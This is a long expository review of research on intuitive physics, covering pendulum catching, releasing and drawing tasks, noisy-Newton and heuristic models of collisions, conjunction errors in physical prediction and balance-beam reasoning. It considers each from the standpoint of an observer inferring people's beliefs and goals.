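The students' errors were also less alike in drawing than in the other two tasks. A typical student's errors correlated with everyone else's average errors at 0.76 in catching and 0.53 in releasing, but at 0.29 in drawing. An observer with no data on a person could therefore use other people's catches to guess reasonably well how that person would catch, but the same approach would work badly for drawings.

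### One belief, two sets of errors

Catching and releasing led to different mistakes, even though a single Newtonian model fitted both. When catching, students typically put the bucket too close to the centre of the screen. When releasing, they often sent the ball past the bucket, though it tended to fall short if the bucket was near the edge. Across matched trials, the errors in the two tasks correlated at only 0.35. The model's errors correlated at only 0.19 despite using the same physics in both tasks, so the students' weak correlation is no reason to think that they used different physics.

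The same mistaken belief about gravity can lead to opposite errors in catching and releasing a ball. Suppose a ball leaves the lowest point of its swing at 2.4 metres per second and falls 1.1 metres, landing about 1.14 metres away. Someone who thinks gravity is a fifth stronger than it is expects the fall to take less time and the ball to land about 1.04 metres away. If they have to catch the ball, they put the bucket 10 centimetres too close. If the bucket is fixed at 1.04 metres and they have to release the ball, they cut the cord at the lowest point and the ball lands 10 centimetres too far.

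Timing errors add another difference. For a bucket at a given height, the ball reaches its furthest possible distance only if it is released at one particular moment. If a person aims for that distance, clicking slightly early or slightly late makes the ball fall short. Their average throw therefore falls short even if they understand the physics perfectly, which may be why the students undershot near the edges. Smith and colleagues explain the different biases more generally as the result of different sources of uncertainty combined with the same equations of motion.

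In the example above, an observer can estimate the gravity the person assumes from their catches and use it to interpret their releases, even though someone looking only at the errors might conclude that the person doesn't use the same belief in both games. When the ball lands 10 centimetres past the bucket, the observer correctly infers that the person was aiming at the bucket, whereas an observer who assumes that the person knows the true gravity would infer that they were aiming 10 centimetres past it.

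The researchers fitted one value of gravity to both the catching and releasing tasks, which assumes that people use the same belief about gravity in both. The model's good fit supports this assumption, but a more direct test would fit a separate value for each task and check whether the predictions improve.

### Seeing the pendulum move

The drawing task also showed the students a still pendulum on paper, while the games showed a moving one. Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of the display from that of the response. In it, 67 students used a mouse to draw the ball's path on a screen. The pendulum was the same as in the catching and releasing games. About half the students watched it swing and then stop at the point where the cord was cut, and the others saw only that final position.

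Seeing the ball move changed students' drawings at two of the four points. At the lowest point of the swing, where the ball is moving fastest, students who had seen it move more often recognised that it would keep going sideways, while those who had seen only the still picture more often drew it falling straight down. At the end of the swing, where the ball should drop vertically, only 6% of students who had seen the motion drew the vertical drop, compared with 24% of those who had seen the still picture. Many of the other students who had seen the motion seemed to think that the ball was still moving.

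At the three points where the correct path is a parabola, the two groups drew it about equally often. The researchers conclude that motion affected the students' beliefs about the ball's velocity but did not improve their understanding of how a ball with that velocity would move. In the notation of T(s'|s,a), motion changed the state s that the students started from and left the law the same. Proffitt and Kaiser thought that animation made the pendulum's state clearer. Here it made the state clearer at the bottom of the swing and less clear at the end.

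The experiment is stronger evidence that seeing motion does not eliminate errors than that students applied exactly the same law to both displays. Different students saw the two displays, and each drew only four paths, so the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement.

### Two systems or one noisy one?

Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to people choosing between two systems of reasoning, weighing precision against effort. Mental simulation gives precise quantities, such as where a ball will cross a line, but takes effort. Verbal rules, such as "the ball is moving right and gravity pulls it down", are easier to use but give only a rough direction. Catching and releasing require precision because a small error makes the ball miss the bucket. Nobody tells people how accurate a drawing has to be, and they may assume that a rough direction is enough. Many of the students' pencil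 lines stopped before reaching the height of the bucket, which fits this explanation.

If people draw badly because they think precision doesn't matter, a drawing task that clearly demands precision should bring their drawings closer to their catches. The researchers suggest testing this prediction.

They also consider a simpler alternative, in which people run the same simulation for every task but read it out less accurately when they draw. Drawing a path requires extracting several points from the simulation, and a few noisy points from a parabola could look like a straight line. The researchers think this is less likely because people make similar errors when they describe motion in words. Hecht and Bertamini found wrong descriptions even from people who hadn't drawn anything, which suggests the descriptions aren't just attempts to explain a bad drawing.

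That argument relies on other experiments, and the drawings alone can't show whether it is right. Random error would not by itself make the drawings err in the opposite direction from the Newtonian model, so the correlation of −0.41 counts against the simplest version of the noise account. But it comes from 12 landing places that the researchers extrapolated from only four diagrams. The weak link between drawings and catches is also hard to interpret, because noisy measurements correlate weakly with everything and each student drew each diagram only once. If students had drawn the same diagram several times, we could check whether each student's drawings were consistent. Consistent drawings that didn't match the catches would be evidence of a different belief.

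Averaging more drawings will help an observer estimate the belief that guides catching if the drawings are noisy readings of that belief. If they come from a separate set of rules, averaging will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong belief.

The design has other weaknesses. The students always drew last, after about 480 trials of catching and releasing. If practice had any effect, it should have made their drawings more accurate, but they may also have been tired or bored. They earned points for hits but not for good drawings. Everyone worked with the same pendulum, so the study can't show whether the gap between drawing and catching is as large for rolling, floating or colliding objects. *Consistent physics underlying ballistic motion prediction* (2013), an earlier study by the same researchers, also found different biases in all three tasks, with the most idiosyncratic ones in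 drawing.

### Throwing, tilting and punching

Other researchers have found gaps between what people do and what they say about the same physical problem. In 1993 Krist, Fieberg and Wilkening asked children and adults to propel a ball off a raised platform so that it hit a target on the floor, and to judge how fast it would need to go. A ball takes longer to fall from a higher platform, so it needs less speed to reach the same target. To hit a target one metre away, it needs a speed of about 3.1 metres per second from a platform half a metre high, but only 2.2 from a platform one metre high. Children adjusted their throws appropriately, but many of them misjudged how height affects the speed needed. Kim and Spelke (1999) cite this work as evidence that children as young as 5 can propel an object correctly and then give a mistaken account of what guided the action.

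People don't always use more accurate physics when they act, though. In Krist's later study, the children who believed the ball would fall straight down acted on that belief when they dropped it. A child's skill at throwing can therefore be better than their stated belief, even if their mistakes when dropping something match that belief. An observer can't assume that every physical action draws on the same accurate model.

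Schwartz and Black (1999) found a similar gap with glasses of water. They asked people whether a wide glass or a narrow one, filled to the same level, would spill first when tilted. The wide one does. If the water is three centimetres below the rim, a glass nine centimetres wide spills at about 34 degrees and one six centimetres wide at 45 degrees. Only 34% of people correctly said the narrow glass had to tilt further. But when people closed their eyes and tilted an empty or imaginary glass until they thought the water would reach the rim, 95% tilted the narrow one further.

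*Learning Through Simulation* treats this as a case of people learning something new by imagining it, since the movement gives them an answer they couldn't reach by thinking about the question. Smith and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by Frick, Huber, Reips and Krist, in which people judged a pendulum's motion more accurately after imagining it swinging. In related tilting experiments, however, people who tilted glasses with weighted bottoms consistently stopped too soon, and people were much less accurate when they had to tilt a glass against gravity than with it. An observer who calibrated on someone tilting a light glass could misread what the same person was trying to do with a heavy one.

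These comparisons all compare a real or imagined action with a judgment, but Zago, Bosco and colleagues (2004), in *Internal models of target motion*, compared two actions. They projected a target that moved down a wide screen, either accelerating or at a constant speed. In one series of experiments, people punched a real ball that fell behind the screen and arrived at the same time as the target. They timed their punches as if gravity were accelerating the target, even when its speed was constant. In another series, without a real ball, people clicked a mouse button to intercept the target. They timed their clicks as if the target moved at a constant speed, even when it accelerated.

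The difference is large enough to affect what an observer infers. If a target is one metre from the point of contact and falling at 3 metres per second, it arrives in 0.33 seconds at a constant speed and in 0.24 seconds under gravity. A person who expects gravity would therefore punch about 0.09 seconds earlier than an observer who calibrated on clicks would predict. An observer who trusted that calibration might infer that the person meant to punch before the target arrived.

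People sometimes expect gravity when they click, however, and not only when they punch. The students in San Diego took gravity into account when they used a mouse to position the bucket. That study recorded where they expected the ball to land but not when, so their timing might still have been wrong. Other experiments did measure timing. In *Catching What We Can't See*, people used a mouse and button to intercept simulated fly balls, and both their clicks and their mouse movements suggested that they expected Earth's gravity. *Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality* reports that people pressed a button at about the right time under Earth's gravity, too early when simulated gravity was weaker and too late when it was stronger.

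One possible reason for the disagreement is that the virtual reality scenes contained objects that showed the scale. Lacquaniti, Bosco and colleagues (2013), in *Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans*, explain that the eye sees only how much an image moves, so the brain needs to know how far away a falling object is to work out how gravity should affect it. They report that people are considerably worse at intercepting accelerating targets when the scene gives no information about distance. If this explanation is right, changing the background could affect a person's expectations as much as replacing a mouse button with a real ball.

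The expectation of gravity is hard to remove once a task has brought it out. Lacquaniti and colleagues report that after 14 days in orbit, astronauts still moved too early to intercept balls that travelled "downward" at a constant speed. With training, the people who punched targets in the 2004 experiments adapted to targets that didn't accelerate, but they did this by changing when they activated their muscles, and they still expected gravity. Zago and Lacquaniti (2005), in *Internal model of gravity for hand interception*, call this parametric adaptation. An observer who saw only the well-timed punches after training might conclude that the person had learned that the target moved at a constant speed, and would then make the wrong prediction if that person had to intercept it in some other way.

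## Can one Newtonian model plus noise explain the differences?

The students in San Diego made different errors when catching the pendulum's ball than when releasing it, yet one set of Newtonian equations fitted both tasks. The noisy-Newton account holds that people use Newtonian laws for intuitive physics in general, and that their mistakes come from misperception and prior expectations. If this is right, a new task can change a person's answers without changing the law they reason with, so an observer could estimate that law once and reuse it. Researchers have developed the account most fully for collisions between two objects.

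### From a noisy reading to a judgment

Suppose ball a runs into ball b and someone has to say which is heavier. They can't see mass, so they have to infer it from how the balls move. They start with a reading of each ball's speed before and after the impact, and every reading contains some error. They also have a prior, which is a set of expectations about which masses and speeds are common. Newton's laws supply the link, because the masses, the speeds before the impact and the bounciness of the collision together determine the speeds after it. The person combines all this using Bayes' rule:

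p(S|O) ∝ p(O|S) × p(S)

S is a possible state of the world, made up of two masses, a degree of bounciness and the true speeds. O is the set of readings. The prior p(S) is zero for states that break Newton's laws. The likelihood p(O|S) is the probability of getting those readings if S were true, which depends on how noisy they are. The posterior p(S|O) is the probability of each state given the readings. To judge which ball is heavier, the person adds up the posterior probability of every state in which a is heavier. A response rule then turns this total into an answer. The person might answer "a" whenever the total is above half, or answer "a" with a probability equal to the total.

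With perfect readings, conservation of momentum gives the mass ratio directly. If u stands for speeds before the impact and v for speeds after it:

m_a/m_b = (v_b − u_b) / (u_a − v_a)

Suppose ball a arrives at 1 metre per second, ball b is at rest, and they leave at 0.2 and 0.8. The ratio of a's mass to b's is (0.8 − 0)/(1 − 0.2) = 1, so the balls are equally heavy. Someone who misreads 0.2 as 0.3 gets a ratio of 1.14 and thinks a is heavier, while someone who misreads it as 0.1 gets 0.89 and thinks b is heavier. If both misreadings are equally common, people will favour each ball about equally often, so noise alone scatters their answers but adds little bias.

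A prior turns the scatter into a bias. The formula implies that a is heavier whenever the speeds after the impact add up to more than the speeds before it. In the example both sums are 1. Suppose the person expects slow movement to be more common than fast movement, a standard assumption in research on speed perception. When unsure, they will settle on a value somewhat below their reading. This shrinks both sums, but not equally, because the sum after an impact is harder to predict. When a moving ball hits a stationary one in a perfectly bouncy collision, that sum can be anything from minus one to three times the incoming speed, depending on the masses.

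If errors and expectations are both normally distributed, and the expectations centre on zero, the best estimate is the reading multiplied by P²/(P² + N²), where P is the spread of the expectations and N is the spread of the errors. Let N be 0.3 for both sums, and let P be 1 before the impact and 1.5 after it. The person estimates the sum before the impact as 0.92 and the sum after it as 0.96. If both of the later speeds shrink in proportion, the mass ratio comes out at 1.06. Doubling the noise raises it to 1.23. This is a simplification, since the full model infers everything together, but it shows why the errors no longer cancel out and consistently make the ball that was moving seem heavier.

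### Two rules of thumb for mass

People tend to overestimate the mass of a moving object that hits a stationary one, which psychologists call the motor object bias. In *Understanding Collision Dynamics*, Gilden and Proffitt (1989) proposed an influential explanation based on two heuristics rather than Newton's laws: a ball that bounces back is lighter than the ball it hit, and the ball moving faster after the impact is lighter. Each heuristic uses a single feature, in keeping with their theory that people judge motion one dimension at a time. When the two features conflict, people go by whichever stands out more.

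To test this, they showed 12 students simulated collisions in which a moving ball hit a stationary one, usually at an angle. They chose the collisions so that each feature either stood out or did not. The students identified the heavier ball correctly this often:

| | Struck ball leaves at a similar speed | Struck ball leaves about twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Both balls move forward** | 77% | 83% |
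| **Incoming ball bounces back** | 83% | 62% |

The students did worst when both features stood out, because the features then suggested different balls were lighter. In one of these collisions, the incoming ball had 60% of the other's mass and bounced back at 35% of its original speed. The heavier ball left at 72% of the incoming ball's original speed, so it seemed lighter by the speed heuristic.

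The 62% average hides a split between students. Each student saw each of the three conflicting collisions four times, and in 22 of the 36 pairings of student and collision, the student gave the same answer every time. If every student had had a 62% chance of being right on each viewing, this would have happened in only about 6 pairings. Most students seem to have relied consistently on one feature, so an observer who calibrated on the group's average would describe hardly any of them accurately.

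The features also affected how different the masses seemed. In the top row of the table, both columns had the same mass ratios, from 1.4 to 1.9, but students rated the difference in mass at an average of 2.1 on a five-point scale when the struck ball shot away and 1.2 when it didn't. Gilden and Proffitt (1994), in *Heuristic judgment of mass ratio in two-body collisions*, later analysed other researchers' data point by point and found that the same two features explained the basic pattern.

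### The same mistakes with Newton's laws

Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013), in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*, argued that people would make these mistakes if they applied Newton's laws to noisy observations. They repeated two experiments by Todd and Warren (1982), in which two squares collided head-on. They analysed judgments from 20 people when both squares were moving and from 22 people when one was stationary. They varied the bounciness, e, which is 1 when the collision loses no energy, as with billiard balls, and close to 0 for lumps of clay.

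People were less accurate when the collision was less bouncy (when e was lower). Noise in the speeds they perceived would explain this. If they worked from exact speeds, e shouldn't affect their accuracy, because it doesn't appear in the formula for the mass ratio. Suppose a ball moving at 1 metre per second hits a stationary ball half as heavy. The speeds after the impact add up to 1.67 when e is 1, but only 1.37 when e is 0.1. To tell that the first ball is heavier, a person has to notice that this sum is greater than 1, and a misreading of the speeds can more easily hide the smaller difference.

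The motor object bias also grew as bounciness fell. In perfectly bouncy collisions (e = 1), people judged the squares equally heavy when the moving one had 91% of the other's mass, which is not reliably different from 100%. This fell to 59% when e was 0.5 and 27% when e was 0.1.

Sanborn and colleagues compared three models using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and gives lower scores to better models. The noisy-Newton and heuristic models had three adjustable parameters each:

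| | Both squares moving | One square stationary |
|---|---|---|
| **Noisy Newton** | 1,398 | 2,011 |
| **Two heuristics** | 1,437 | 2,522 |
| **Exact speeds, noisy answer** | 1,999 | 2,927 |

The heuristics did almost as well when both squares were moving, but clearly failed when one was stationary and the collision was least bouncy. If the moving square has a third of the other's mass, the struck square leaves 57% faster than the one that hit it. If it has three times the other's mass, the struck square leaves only 14% faster. People who took the faster square to be lighter would therefore call the moving square heavier at least as often when it was lighter as when it was heavier. But participants chose it more often as its mass increased.

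The account also explains an odd result from another of Gilden and Proffitt's experiments. Hiding the incoming ball until impact made 24 students more accurate when that ball was heavier (94% correct instead of 87%) and less accurate when it was lighter (42% instead of 60%). Someone who can't see the incoming ball's speed has to estimate it from what they know about the collision and from a prior that favours slow speeds, which increases the bias towards judging the incoming ball heavier.

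The comparison doesn't show how individuals make these judgments. Sanborn and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone, so their model gives everyone the same uncertainty about a given collision. The students in Gilden and Proffitt's study mostly stuck to one answer each but disagreed with each other. Different priors might produce this pattern even if everyone's intuitive model followed Newton's laws, but Sanborn and colleagues did not test their model on the angled collisions that Gilden and Proffitt used.

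### From mass to causes

A shared law should help to explain more than one kind of judgment, so Sanborn and colleagues applied their model to whether one object seems to make another move, a question that the psychologist Albert Michotte made famous. Thirty people watched a grey square approach a white one and stop, after which the white square moved away. The speeds, the gap between the squares and the delay before the white one moved all varied. Half the people judged whether the grey square caused the movement, and the other half judged whether they were seeing a real collision or a random combination of speeds, gap and delay. The two groups' average answers correlated at 0.998 across the different kinds of display, which suggests that people judge physical causes by asking whether a real collision would look like that.

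When the white square left faster than the grey one had arrived, people accepted the collision less readily than when it left more slowly. This fits Newton's laws, although Michotte had considered it a paradox because a larger effect gave a weaker impression of a cause. If a moving object hits a stationary one of equal mass, the struck object leaves with between half and all of the moving object's original speed. It can't leave faster unless it has its own source of energy.

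The researchers kept the speed parameters they had used for mass judgments and added three more, for the noise in the gap, the noise in the delay and the threshold for saying that a collision had happened. The model predicted 73% of individual answers, the same as a benchmark based on the participants' own average answers. So the same prior and noise for speed worked for both types of judgment, but each needed its own response rule. The model also underestimated the effect of relative speed. People were 14 percentage points more likely to see a collision when the white square left at no more than half the grey square's speed than when it left at twice the grey square's speed or more, whereas the model predicted a difference of 7 points.

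A further experiment suggests how wording might change people's judgments without changing the physical law they apply. The researchers told some participants nothing about the squares' masses and said their answers were a matter of subjective impression. These participants reported causes less often than people who knew that the masses were equal and had to identify real collisions. The model reproduced this difference when the researchers stopped requiring the masses to be equal. But the instructions also differed in other ways, so the assumption about mass may not fully explain the difference.

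People's judgments of force are harder to fit into this account. When two objects collide, they exert equal force on each other, but people usually think that the moving object exerts a force and the stationary one merely resists. Sanborn and colleagues accept this as an apparent exception, but suggest that people may mean something different by "force" than physicists do.

### Towers and bounces

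A tower of blocks, unlike a single collision, is too complex to solve with an equation. Smith cites Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), who propose that people handle such scenes with their mental physics engine. On this account, people judge whether a tower will fall by simulating it several times from slightly different starting positions, because they aren't sure exactly where the blocks are. They estimate the probability that it will fall as the proportion of simulations in which it does.

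For example, a block stays up if its centre is one centimetre inside the edge of the block below. If the person's errors about the block's position have a standard deviation of one centimetre, it falls in about 16% of their simulated runs. If a tower needs four such blocks to stay up, and the errors are independent, at least one falls in about half of the runs. The person will then think a tower that would stand is about as likely to fall as not, even though their physics is correct.

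People can also use the same simulation to infer a cause from its outcome. In *Inferring mass in complex physical scenes via probabilistic simulation*, people predicted whether towers would fall, watched what happened, and then said which blocks were heavier. They quickly learned the blocks' relative masses. *Inferring Mass in Complex Scenes by Mental Simulation* (2016) reports three experiments in which people made such judgments accurately and kept refining them. A model based on noisy simulation predicted their answers well, which suggests that people use the same mechanism to predict events and to infer hidden properties.

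In these examples the noise comes from what the person sees, but the simulated motion can also be noisy. Smith and Vul (2013), in *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics*, tried to separate the two. They measured how accurately people perceived an object's initial motion, then asked them to predict where it would go after it passed out of sight and bounced. Perceptual noise and simple heuristics couldn't account for the predictions. People also seemed to allow for unpredictability in the motion itself. As Smith explains in his thesis, a ball may not bounce cleanly because the ball or the wall is imperfect.

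One could tell these sources apart by adding bounces while keeping the distance the same, which increases the error only if the simulated motion is noisy. As an invented example, suppose someone misjudges the ball's direction by about 2 degrees. After the ball travels a metre, their prediction will be about 3.5 centimetres off, whether it went straight or bounced cleanly. If their simulation also adds a random error of about 4 degrees to the direction at each bounce, a bounce halfway along raises the typical error to about 4.9 centimetres.

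The difference between perceptual noise and noise in the motion matters for reward inference. Perceptual noise gives the person the wrong starting state s, while noise in the motion is part of the dynamics belief B(s'|s,a) and spreads its probability over several next states. Someone who expects unpredictable bounces will aim well away from a hazard. An observer who assumes this person expects perfectly predictable bounces may conclude that the person dislikes being anywhere near the hazard.

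Smith and Vul also found that people's predictions were biased towards places where they generally expected objects to end up. If someone's responses drift towards the middle of a screen for this reason, an observer could easily mistake that expectation for a preference.

### Can noise and priors explain any mistake?

A researcher who can choose the noise and the prior freely can fit a Newtonian model to almost any mistake. For example, the walkers who dropped a ball from directly above the target behaved as if k were 0 in the release formula x = g − k·v·t. But someone who understands inertia perfectly and believes that their own speed v is close to zero would let go at the same point. A Newtonian model with a strong prior for slow movement would therefore explain the walkers' behavior without a straight-down belief.

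This explanation fits the drop but requires an implausible amount of noise. The formula for shrinking a reading implies that a walker would perceive 1.5 metres per second as 0.15 only if the errors in their readings were three times as large as the spread of their expectations. People presumably know their own walking speed better than that. The explanation can be tested by giving people clearer information about their speed, which should reduce an error that comes from a prior but not one that comes from a faulty law.

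Sanborn and colleagues use earlier research to limit some of their model's assumptions. They assume that errors grow with speed, as perception experiments have found, and they borrow the preference for slow speeds from vision research. They also checked whether their results depended on exact values by changing the settings one at a time, in most cases from a quarter to four times the original value. Less bouncy collisions produced lower accuracy in all 16 variations, and the average motor object bias appeared in 94% of them. But they chose the amount of noise and the strength of the prior to match people's judgments. Smith and Vul had less freedom to do this because they measured perceptual noise directly.

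A stronger reply is that the model correctly predicted a new result. Researchers later showed 42 people collisions in which one square sometimes vanished at the moment of impact. When it did, people couldn't compare the two final speeds, so the two heuristics should have left them guessing. The noisy-Newton model, with its parameters unchanged, predicted that they would still do better than chance. They were right 62% to 68% of the time, depending on which square vanished and how.

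The model also predicted that a bouncier collision would make the incoming square seem heavier or lighter depending on which square people could see afterwards. More bounce sends the struck square away faster, so people who see only that square should judge the incoming one to be heavier. It also leaves the incoming square with less forward speed, so people who see only the incoming square should judge it to be lighter. Both effects appeared, and none of the parameter values the researchers tried made the model predict the opposite.

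The experiment still didn't rule out every shortcut, because a weighted sum of the visible speeds also fitted the answers well, although it doesn't explain why people would use those weights. And when neither square vanished, the motor object bias was no larger for less bouncy collisions, contrary to earlier findings and the model's prediction.

Other results suggest that perception and physical knowledge may not be fully separate. *Velocity—Not Perceived as Such* reports that, across three experiments with 176 people, heavier-looking objects seemed to move more slowly than lighter-looking ones at the same speed. Sanborn and colleagues assume that a square's mass doesn't affect how people perceive its speed. They could reasonably add a prior that heavy things tend to move slowly, but each such addition makes it easier for their model to fit people's mistakes after the fact.

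Misperception can't explain all the differences either. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* points out that direct perceptual errors are too rare to explain the full range of people's mistakes about physics, and attributes many of them to overgeneralising from experience with objects. In Bayesian terms, this could mean applying a prior from one setting to another where it doesn't fit. People also break the rules of probability in some physical judgments, which a badly chosen prior alone can't explain.

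### What can an observer carry over?

If the noisy-Newton account is right, an observer can assume that people use the same Newtonian laws in every task, and expect the noise, the priors and the response rule to vary. A poor view increases the noise, and instructions and experience change the priors. For example, training greatly reduces the motor object bias, and Sanborn and colleagues can reproduce this by assuming that people learn which initial speeds to expect in the experiment while their knowledge of Newton's laws stays the same.

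Suppose someone has to place a cup where a ball will land after rolling off a table at 1 metre per second. The ball falls for 0.45 seconds and lands 45 centimetres from the table. In good light, with the same prior and noise as in the collision example, the person underestimates the speed and puts the cup at about 41 centimetres. In poor light, with twice the noise, they put it at about 33 centimetres. An observer who calibrates in good light and treats the 4-centimetre error as fixed will conclude that the person in poor light meant to put the cup 8 centimetres short of where they thought the ball would land. But an observer who keeps the Newtonian law and the prior and re-estimates the noise will correctly infer that the person wanted to catch the ball.

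There is some evidence that people carry physical knowledge from one task to another. In *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects' masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, participants slid virtual pucks towards a target by holding down a button. The press must be twice as long if the puck is twice as heavy or the target is four times as far away. Participants never felt the pucks' weight, but they adjusted their presses using what they had learned about the masses from watching the pucks collide. Because the same people did both tasks, this is more direct evidence of transfer than fitting one set of parameters to separate groups.

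But people may not have a general law to carry over. Sanborn and colleagues show that someone could make similar judgments just by comparing a new collision with remembered ones. They gave each simulated person 50 noisy memories of collisions between objects of very different mass, and the resulting predictions were close to those of the full model, even for objects of similar mass. Such a person would seem to know Newton's laws as long as new events resembled the remembered ones, but an observer would have little reason to trust a Newtonian model to predict that person's judgments about an unfamiliar machine.

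Sanborn and colleagues also acknowledge that a single body of accurate knowledge doesn't explain why people do worse with diagrams than with animations. They suggest that people's knowledge of mechanics may be local, working with the speeds and positions they normally perceive but not with other representations of the same problem. That would fit the difference between the San Diego students' catches and their drawings.

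## When do people use shortcuts instead of simulation?

The noisy-Newton account fits judgments about collisions well, but people who can simulate an event don't always do so. They may know a rule that takes less work, and that rule may be wrong. If people switch between rules and simulation, an observer needs to know what makes them switch, because the dynamics belief that fits their behaviour will change too.

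### What a mental physics engine can't do

*Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) argues that simulation makes up at most a small part of how people reason about the physical world. One reason is that a physics engine needs a full description of the starting situation. Suppose an airline loses your locked suitcase, and it turns up three days later in the wrong city, battered but still locked. You know far too little about its journey to simulate it, but you know the shirt you packed is still inside because things in a closed container stay there.

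People also use such rules when they could simulate. Davis and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Smith, Dechter and others, in which people watched a ball bounce around a table and kept guessing which of two targets it would reach first. A noisy simulation explained most of their guesses. But in some layouts every possible path reached the same target first, and in those people gave the right answer much earlier than the simulation predicted.

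Even simulation depends on a choice of model, which has to come from outside the simulation. An engine can treat a pendulum's weight as a point moving on a circle, but only while the string is taut. If the string is loose, twisted or tangled, the engine needs a different model. The mind might hold several engines, but it would then need some way to choose among them.

For reward inference, the most important objection to the theory of noisy Newtonian simulation is that people's accuracy varies between tasks that share the same physics. A balance beam is a kind of block tower, yet people make systematic errors about beams that Marcus and Davis could not attribute to misperception. The critics argue that the theory makes no general, testable predictions until someone specifies which problems people solve with this kind of simulation.

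The critique's evidence that people have alternatives to simulation is stronger than its evidence of how often they use them. The critique acknowledges that simulation works well for predictions over moderate distances and times when people have complete information and a good theory of the physics. Many calibration tasks, such as catching a ball, meet these conditions.

### Judging two events likelier than one

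Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. *Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, 2020) found that people break this rule when they predict physical events. Sixty people watched clips of a ball falling towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew across and might hit it. Each clip stopped after about 0.7 seconds, before any collision. Eight of the scenes appeared twice, with other scenes in between. People estimated how likely the ball was to end up on the grass in one showing, and how likely the cannonball was to hit the ball and the ball then to end up on the grass in the other. On average, 72% of people rated the two events together as more likely than the ball ending up on the grass.

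A further experiment tested 100 people on three new types of scene:

| Scene | One event | Both events | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Falling ball and cannonball** | 37.4% | 44.7% | 7.3 points |
| **Two balls flying towards a bucket** | 33.1% | 43.2% | 10.1 points |
| **One ball that may bounce off a backstop into a tube** | 31.0% | 34.7% | 3.7 points |
| **Still picture of a block tower, with one block of unknown weight** | 40.0% | 44.8% | 4.8 points |

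In another experiment, with 180 people, the gap was about 7 points whichever of three wordings they saw, including one that asked how likely it was that "both will happen". This suggests that the gap doesn't arise because people misread the longer question, for example as asking what would happen if the cannonball hit.

Noise in a single simulator shouldn't produce this error. Suppose someone imagines the scene 100 times, and the ball ends up on the grass in 40 of those runs. The runs in which the cannonball also hits the ball are among those 40, so there can't be more than 40 of them. Noise can change the 40 to 30 or 50, but the runs with both events still can't outnumber the runs in which the ball ends up on the grass. If the person runs a fresh batch for each question, chance will sometimes make both events together seem more likely than the ball ending up on the grass, but not on average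 across many people and scenes.

Ludwin-Peery and colleagues acknowledge that people might still simulate correctly but combine the runs in a biased way. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that the conjunction error appeared in some new types of scene but not in others.

In *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021), the same group found that people also routinely lost track of which object was which and often predicted events in the wrong order. A simulator that moved every object forward together would make neither mistake. Davis and colleagues add that people had trouble following ten objects and often failed to notice when one or two appeared or disappeared.

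### Simulating only part of the scene

These results rule out a simulator that includes everything, but people may simulate some objects and leave out others. *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* (Bass, Smith and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to explain the conjunction error. People sometimes leave out the cannonball when asked only whether the ball will end up on the grass, because that question doesn't mention it, but they include it when asked about both events.

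Let H mean that the cannonball hits the ball, and G that the ball ends up on the grass. Let p(S) be the probability that someone simulates the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. Their answers will then be:

p(G) = p(S) × [p(H) × p(G|H) + (1 − p(H)) × p(G|no H)] + (1 − p(S)) × p(G|no H)

p(H and G) = p(H) × p(G|H)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the ball starts above the hole. The cannonball has a 60% chance of hitting the ball. The ball reaches the grass 80% of the time if it is hit and 10% of the time if it isn't. The probability that the cannonball hits the ball and the ball reaches the grass is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. The probability that the ball reaches the grass, whether or not it is hit, is 52% for someone who simulates everything and 10% for someone who leaves out the cannonball. If people include the cannonball 87% of the time, their average estimate that the ball reaches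 the grass is 46.5%, slightly less than the 48% they give for both events.

Bass and colleagues asked 60 people to estimate each of these probabilities for 15 scenes. That left only p(S) to fit, and the best value was 0.87. Across scenes, the model's predictions of the gap between the two answers correlated with the actual gaps at 0.91. In the four scenes most like the original ones, people wrongly rated the two events together as more likely than one alone, by an average of 9 points. Across all 15 scenes, they correctly rated the two together as less likely, by about 6 points on average.

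The explanation may still be incomplete. If p(S) is 0.87, the formulas limit the error to 13% of the probability people give to both events. For the original cannonball scenes, that limit is less than 6 points, but the actual error was 7.3. The estimate of p(S) is uncertain enough to allow for the difference, but people also made the error in some scenes where the model predicted little or none. Bass and colleagues didn't test the towers or the backstop. Only one object moves in the backstop scenes, so for the explanation to apply there, people would have to leave out a stationary obstacle in that object's path.

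If the explanation is right, the wording of a question can change which objects a person's dynamics belief covers. An observer who names every object in a calibration question may estimate a more complete belief than the one the person acts on unprompted. The experiment also doesn't show whether 13% of people always leave out the cannonball or everyone does so 13% of the time, and the difference matters.

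Bass and colleagues suggest that partial simulation may also explain why people expect an object dropped from an aeroplane to fall straight down. They might simulate the fall but leave out the horizontal velocity. Both this partial simulation and a straight-down law give k = 0 in the release formula, so an observer couldn't tell from the drop alone which one a person was using.

### Trying a rule first

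Balance beams are a good test of how people combine rules with simulation, because psychologists have usually explained people's judgments about beams with rules and their judgments about block towers with simulation. A beam tips towards the side with more torque, which is weight multiplied by distance from the pivot. In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children follow a series of increasingly complex rules. The simplest is that the heavier side goes down. Children later learn to compare distances when the weights are equal, and some eventually learn to multiply weight by distance.

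In *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum showed 98 people realistic pictures of beams and asked whether each would tip left, tip right or balance. Depending on the experiment, the beams held irregular shapes or blocks of wood, brick and iron, or had a wide or off-centre pivot. Even on the plainest beams, Siegler's method of matching each person to a rule failed for 41 of the 98. In earlier studies, which often used simple diagrams, it typically failed for fewer than 10%. The realistic pictures may have led more people to simulate, although many of the earlier participants were children.

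The researchers found that they could explain people's answers with two sequences of steps and some guessing. The longer sequence is:

1. If the two sides look symmetrical, answer "balance".
2. If one side looks noticeably heavier, answer that it will go down.
3. Otherwise, simulate the beam and give the result.

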